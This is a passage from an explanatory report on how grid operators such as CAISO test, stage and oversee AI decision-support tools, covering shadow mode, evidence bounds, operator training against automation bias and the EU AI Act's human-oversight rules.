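On the remaining 52% of days, there was no margin. The surprise is in the last two rows, because a 50th percentile should cover half the errors, not four fifths. The main reason is that the regression predicts the worst of the four quarter-hours in each hour. If the four errors were unrelated, a margin with an even chance of covering all of them would have to cover each one with probability *p*, where

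*p*⁴ = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 0.84

If the four errors were always identical, *p* would be 0.5. Real errors fall in between, so someone who chose "50th" to get a moderate margin got a fairly generous one. The 97.5th percentile estimate, which matters on the most dangerous days, is based on very few cases, because the regression uses 180 past days for each hour and only 4 or 5 of them lie in the top 2.5%.

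The daily choice has since lost much of its importance. On 1 May 2026, CAISO's day-ahead market began buying a reserve product for the same kind of error, with a fixed target of covering 90%. In June, the product covered more than its target in CAISO's own area. CAISO may later raise the target to the 97.5th percentile at all times. Its market monitors object that staff had thought a margin that large was necessary on only 4% of days. Operators can still adjust the forecast by hand, and if they keep adding their old margin on top of the new reserve, California will pay twice to cover the same error.

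## Shadow operation, staged rollout and training

A TSO can limit the harm from a bad surprise by increasing a new decision-support tool's influence in stages, moving to the next stage only when the current one has produced enough evidence. It can test the software in advance, but it can't fully test how a whole control room will use it. CAISO faced similar uncertainty when it began buying its new reserve, because nobody could be sure that operators would drop their old margins.

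### Five stages

No TSO appears to have published its full criteria for moving a tool from one stage to the next. The table is therefore a proposal, based partly on what earlier experiments did not record.

| Stage | What the TSO records | Who decides to proceed | What sends the tool back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Each proposal, its simulated result and what operators did at the time | Engineers who did not build the tool | A harmful proposal that nobody can explain |
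| Shadow mode | Live proposals with their input data, time and software version | The head of operations, with operators' representatives | Late or missing output, or more errors than in replay |
| Advice to a few operators | Decisions before and after the advice, checks made, reasons for refusal | The head of operations, after hearing from those operators | An operator follows a harmful proposal, or cannot check proposals in time |
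| Advice to all operators | The same for a sample of shifts, plus complaints and near misses | The TSO's executives | A new model version, or a grid change outside the tested range |
| Wider authority | Every action the tool starts, every override, and how long operators need to take over | The executives, and a regulator where the rules require it | An action outside the agreed limits, or a failed takeover |

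CAISO follows at least part of this pattern. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write for CAISO that every potential AI capability will go through testing, review and executive approval. Any operator should be able to stop using the tool immediately without asking permission, no matter who approves each stage.

In a replay, engineers must give the tool only the data that operators had at the time. If the forecast at 13:10 was 2,000 megawatts of wind power and the archive also holds the actual output of 1,600, a tool that receives the actual output has an easier problem than operators had. The advantage of a replay is that engineers choose the cases, so they can include every emergency of the past ten years.

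Shadow mode means running the tool on live data without letting its output affect operation. It exposes faults that don't show up in clean archived data, such as a measurement that arrives late, a substation that has been renamed, or a calculation that takes seven minutes when the grid data changes every five. The output should stay out of the control room, because operators who see it may act on it. NESO's solar nowcast was therefore not in shadow mode while it was displayed in the control room, even if operators used another forecast for planning.

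A TSO can first observe reliance in live operation when it gives the advice to a few operators. Volunteers may be unusually keen on the tool, so the group should include sceptics and people on night shifts. GridOptions was close to this stage when TenneT studied its eight users. A limited trial can also affect people who don't have the tool. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which the grid's performance began to decline as more of the simulated operators had AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of options, and the others struggled to understand the unexpected moves. No real operators took part, but the result is a good reason to tell neighbouring control rooms about a trial.

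Giving a tool wider authority requires new evidence, because a good record at the earlier stages reflects the work of both the tool and the operators. Suppose 2% of a tool's proposals would cause harm if carried out, and operators catch 90% of those. Only 0.2% of proposals then cause harm, but 2% would if the tool acted alone.

TSOs have shown little public interest in going that far. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that GridOptions offers only the mode in which people keep full control. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, held a meeting on AI in October 2026. Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that autonomous operation is not the aim. PJM already uses an AI tool to review applications from new power plants, where an error is less urgent than on a live grid.

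### What shadow mode cannot show

In shadow mode, nobody carries out the tool's proposals, so their outcomes can only be simulated. Suppose the tool proposes splitting a substation, and the simulation shows a line's loading falling to 88%. The operator pays for a change in generation instead, and the meters then read 96%. The 88% can't be checked against measurements because the substation was never split. Engineers can, however, simulate the operator's action and compare the result with the meter readings. If the simulation gives 93%, it is three percentage points too low for the change in generation, and its error may be larger for the split, which alters the flows more.

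This problem is worse when a tool plans several actions in sequence. Whenever the operator acts differently, the tool's next proposal starts from the grid the operator produced, not the one the tool's advice would have produced. Operators keep the real grid close to its usual layout, so shadow mode would rarely test the heavily switched layouts in which Lehna and colleagues' agents often failed.

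Agreement with operators does not show that a tool is right, though it is a tempting measure of success because it is easy to count. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 proposals, operators independently choose the same action as the tool in 900 cases. Engineers study the other 100 and judge the tool's action better in 40, worse in 25 and about equal in 35. Scoring the tool by its 90% agreement rate counts all 100 as failures, including the 40 in which engineers preferred its action.

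The 900 agreements may also include mistakes that the tool and the operators share, particularly if the tool learned from operators' past decisions or uses the same forecast as they do. Engineers could check a random 100 of them. Even if they found no mistakes, up to about 27 of the 900 (3%) could still be wrong.

A trial lasting a few months may include no emergencies. If a control room has six serious emergencies a year, occurring at random, there is a 22% chance that a three-month trial will include none. The TSO would need to run the trial for about 20 months to expect ten. A trial from April to June might also finish before the first heat wave.

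Shadow mode also can't show whether operators would rely too much on the tool, because they have no opportunity to follow it. A simulator can provide both emergencies and operators who can act on the tool's advice. PNNL is working with Amazon Web Services to test AI tools on different scenarios in its replica control room, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. However, simulations include only emergencies that someone has thought of, and operators know that no city will lose power.

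### What 300 good recommendations prove

A TSO may be pleased to find no harmful proposal among the first 300. By the same zero-failure bound that applied to TenneT's eight operators,

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The record therefore does not rule out a rate of one harmful proposal in 100. At that rate, a tool that makes ten proposals a day would produce a harmful one every ten days on average. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the TSO would need about 3,000 proposals without a harmful one.

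The 300 proposals must also be independent. If they came from 20 stormy days with 15 proposals each, many would concern the same lines and weather. With a correlation of 0.2 between proposals on the same day, they would be equivalent to only about 79 independent ones, and the bound would rise to 3.7%. The bound also does not apply to kinds of day that were missing from the trial, so 300 good proposals in spring would not limit the failure rate in an ice storm.

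Retraining weakens this evidence because the 300 proposals came from a model that is no longer in use. A new version can be more accurate overall but get some cases wrong that the old one got right. For example, if the old model was right in 950 of 1,000 replayed cases and the new one in 960, the new model may have corrected 35 mistakes and introduced 25. An operator who learned from the old model which kinds of proposal to trust may accept some of those new mistakes.

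Frequent retraining limits how much evidence can be gathered about each version of a tool. If the tool makes three proposals a day and the developers retrain it every 90 days, each version produces only 270 live proposals. Even with a perfect record, the bound for one version could not fall below about 1.1%. But the grid changes, so a model that nobody retrains will eventually be out of date.

The TSO can rerun the replay cases on each new version, as long as the developers never train on those cases. It can then run the new version in shadow mode while operators continue to use the old one. Cases where the two versions differ deserve the closest review. Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen needs less testing than training on another year of data. For a language-model assistant, replacing the model or the documents it searches can change its answers even if the rest of the software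 stays the same.

### California's outage assistant

The fullest public record of a recent rollout comes from CAISO, but it concerns planned maintenance rather than remedial actions. When a company wants to take a line or power plant out of service, it sends CAISO a request, and staff check the details against other records, procedures and simulations. Genie, an assistant built by the software company OATI, uses language models to look for anomalies in the requests, find similar past cases and suggest next steps. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (21 July 2025) described the pilot as the first time a US grid operator had deployed AI to streamline its processes. That can be true only of generative AI, because ERCOT was already using neural networks to forecast demand.

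According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, OATI spent several months in sessions with more than 200 CAISO staff from across the organisation, then wrote artificial test cases. By July 2025, staff were separately testing four agents, each a program for one part of the job. The plan was to test them in parallel next and add them to CAISO's existing software step by step. The agents need to be tested together because mistakes can accumulate. If a job needs all four, and each is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the others', the whole job will be right only about 81% of the time.

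In CAISO's 2025 account, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe Genie as a prototype and say its expected benefits depend on meeting performance targets, which they do not give. They write that users would be able to test it by the end of that year and that its suggestions would remain advisory.

In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro (2026), a senior vice-president of the vendor, OATI, describes a conference panel at which Gopinathan presented CAISO's results. By this vendor's account, Genie is now in live use and analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Looking up a procedure takes seconds instead of minutes. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

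Genie's eight minutes for 500 requests is about one second each, whereas staff had spent around 40 hours on each day's outages. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people still review the requests after Genie has finished. Latitude Media reported that CAISO's first measure of success would be the total time operators need for reviews, and that CAISO was working out a baseline. Khuhro doesn't give the total review time with Genie, or the rate of missed problems or false flags.

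The missing error rates matter most for requests that Genie does not flag, because reviewers may spend less time on them and let a mistake into the studies that operators use later. When someone at the panel asked how to test for missed events, the answer, as Khuhro summarises it, was to compare the AI with classical methods, validate each use separately and keep people as a second line of defence. That defence works only if people keep checking where the tool has found nothing, which many students in Skitka's experiment failed to do.

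### AINETUS, ODAL and the Smarter E panel

The European projects are at earlier stages. AINETUS, the open-source assistant from AI4REALNET, is in the "Sandbox" stage at LF Energy, which invites TSOs to help validate the assistant's components in the real world. The AINETUS agents are trained and validated in the Grid2Op simulator. Bessa planned releases for March and September 2026, but a release doesn't show that a control room uses the software. Neither source gives results from live operation.

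ODAL is a German government-funded project to develop assistance functions for control rooms. According to Fraunhofer IOSB-AST's *ODAL*, one function will detect and explain unusual grid conditions, and another will generate scenarios for stress tests. The partners plan to build the functions into the modular control system of the TSO 50Hertz and test them in a real-time simulation. They meet regularly with Siemens and the TSOs 50Hertz, TenneT and TransnetBW. The tests will show whether the functions work with a real TSO's software, which many research prototypes never do. But the simulation comes before shadow mode, and Fraunhofer gives no results or dates for later stages.

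The scenario generator is meant for training operators and validating the assistance functions. Developers who also use its scenarios to improve a function would need a separate set of scenarios for the final test.

The announcement for The smarter E Europe's June panel *What Does It Take for a Grid Operator to Trust AI* (2026) says speakers would share concrete results from deployed systems, but the published summary names no such system and gives no figures. The six speakers came mainly from manufacturers, a research company and industry associations. One represented E-REDES, which runs a distribution grid in Portugal, and none represented a TSO. The panel is therefore a place to look for names of tools, but it does not document a rollout.

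Vendors' reports can still be accurate, and a TSO also has reasons to present a project as a success. But a TSO, unlike a vendor, can publish what happened after its staff followed or rejected the advice. For Genie, the most useful next publication would be a count of the problems that people found and Genie missed.

### Training with false readings and wrong advice

Operators need to practise with a tool both when it works and when it fails. PNNL used a similar idea long before today's AI tools. *Using bad data to train good grid dispatchers* (Dagle, 2006) describes a simulator course in which instruments gave false readings. The course aimed to make operators lose track of the grid's true state and learn to recover, much as airline pilots practise with failed instruments. PNNL wanted to find out whether greater awareness helped people recognise and diagnose abnormal conditions, but the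 published summary reports no measured effect.

A modern version could include a wrong recommendation, such as a switching action based on a measurement that stopped changing 20 minutes earlier. The operator would have to notice the frozen value, check it by telephone and find another remedy. In the study by Manzey and colleagues, students who had already seen the aid fail were less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis, which supports this kind of practice. Certified operators might respond differently, and one dramatic failure could also make them reject good advice.

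PNNL is developing an AI literacy course for people without a technical background in AI. Fallon lists modules on basic definitions, evaluating a system's performance and data, and how well it works under unfamiliar conditions. The course can be general or cover a specific tool. In the tool-specific example, operators study part of the training data, separate the cases the model classified correctly from those it misclassified, and note what the cases in each group have in common.

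The closest test of this exercise was PNNL's pilot with one expert and one classifier. Its results were discouraging, but it was too small to rule out a benefit. Fallon reports no effect of the AI course on operators' decisions.

PNNL also has a 12-hour course in critical thinking, which does not depend on any AI tool. It begins with a refresher and an unguided simulated exercise. Trainees then learn, through lectures, simulations and discussions, to assess a situation, draw conclusions and choose an action. The course ends with a case study for several operators. Researchers assess whether people find the relevant information, reach the right conclusion from it and identify their own assumptions.

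The opening exercise and final case could show whether performance improves, but only if they are equally difficult. Even then, some improvement would come from getting used to the simulator. A fair test would compare trainees with operators who had spent the same 12 hours in ordinary training. It would also give both groups good and bad recommendations, because a course that taught people to reject every recommendation would reduce over-reliance too.

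PNNL's *Human Factors Research for a Safer, More Reliable Grid* sets appropriate trust as the goal, which keeps both misuse and disuse low. A TSO's training should therefore include cases where the operator ought to accept an unfamiliar but sound proposal. Operators also need regular practice without the tool so that they can still do the work themselves if the tool is moved back to an earlier rollout stage.

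### How a working tool loses trust

No published study appears to have followed operators' trust in a grid tool for months after launch. The evidence on the likely causes of a loss of trust therefore comes from short experiments and from complaints about existing software.

A visible error is the best-documented cause of lost trust, since students trusted the life-support aid less after it made one. Operators talk at shift handover, so those who never saw the error will probably hear about it too, but they may not hear that the tool had been right for three months.

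Unexplained updates can make an operator's experience with a tool misleading. An operator may know from experience that a tool overstates the benefit of switching at one substation. If a new version corrects this without notice, the operator will keep allowing for an error that no longer exists. If the new version introduces an error elsewhere, the operator will have no experience of it to draw on. A useful notice would identify the affected cases and describe the change, for example "loadings at North substation are now about 5% lower," rather than just announce improved performance.

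Operators have less reason to use a tool if it requires extra data entry. If an operator spends 30 seconds entering information for each of 40 proposals, the tool takes 20 minutes of the shift before it saves any time. The unconnected topology tools that NESO reviewed would create similar work. Genie avoids some of it by appearing inside outage software that CAISO's reviewers already use.

Leaving feedback unanswered may do lasting damage, because operators learn that reporting a fault achieves nothing. Suppose an operator rejects a proposal with the note "crew on site" and sees the same proposal ten minutes later. Developers may need weeks to connect the tool to the maintenance schedule, but they can reply the same day and suppress that proposal for the rest of the shift. Khuhro writes that operators' daily feedback should determine what developers work on, but that live feedback should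 not retrain the model automatically. That separation is sensible because a refusal may reflect a temporary condition, and a model that learned from it immediately might not propose the action even after the crew has left.

After a harmful proposal, the TSO should start the repair by finding the cause. It can withdraw the affected function, rerun past cases to find similar failures, and tell operators what went wrong. It should then show operators the corrected version on the case that failed and on cases the tool previously got right. An apology may improve trust sooner, but trust should rise only if the tool has improved. Ideally, operators would keep checking carefully as their trust recovered, as the students with the life-support aid did.

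### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider, which supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider may build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, which here would be the TSO. These safeguards and measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and use.

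The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. Article 14 names automation bias and requires the system to enable people "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, especially when it recommends decisions.

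Skitka's test of the "Verify" label suggests that awareness alone may not achieve much. Article 14 doesn't require a test of whether people reject bad advice or set a maximum rate of over-reliance. A TSO that wants to know whether oversight works would still have to measure it, for example with a two-stage test.

Whether a grid tool is high-risk depends mainly on whether it is a "safety component" in the supply of electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from draft guidelines:

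| Grid tool | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on critical functions such as grid stability | High-risk |
| Detects anomalies for an operator to check | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts energy demand | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts grid imbalances under a person's supervision | Not high-risk |
| Warns the control room of a likely outage | Not high-risk |

The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart, since an operator might check an anomaly to make a decision about stability. The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. It points out that a false warning would not cause an outage and that the system is only one precaution among several. It does not discuss a missed warning, although FirstEnergy's operators were misled when their alarms stayed silent before the 2003 blackout.

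The draft examples do not include a tool that recommends switching actions or one that classifies a grid state as secure. Both could qualify as safety components, because a harmful recommendation or a false all-clear might contribute to a blackout. The provider of a switching tool might reply that its purpose is to reduce costs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance and performance optimisation. But it still counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so calling a tool an optimiser does not by itself settle the matter.

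The draft guidelines date from 19 May 2026, before this amendment became law, and are not binding. The final version should appear by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Until then, a TSO cannot be sure how authorities will classify a recommender.

The amendment also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. Until December 2027, European TSOs can take a tool through every stage of a rollout without a binding EU rule on how operators oversee it.

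A separate training duty applies to providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, but the same amendment weakened it. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development. A TSO could argue that it complies whether it shows its operators an hour of slides or has them catch planted errors in a simulator.
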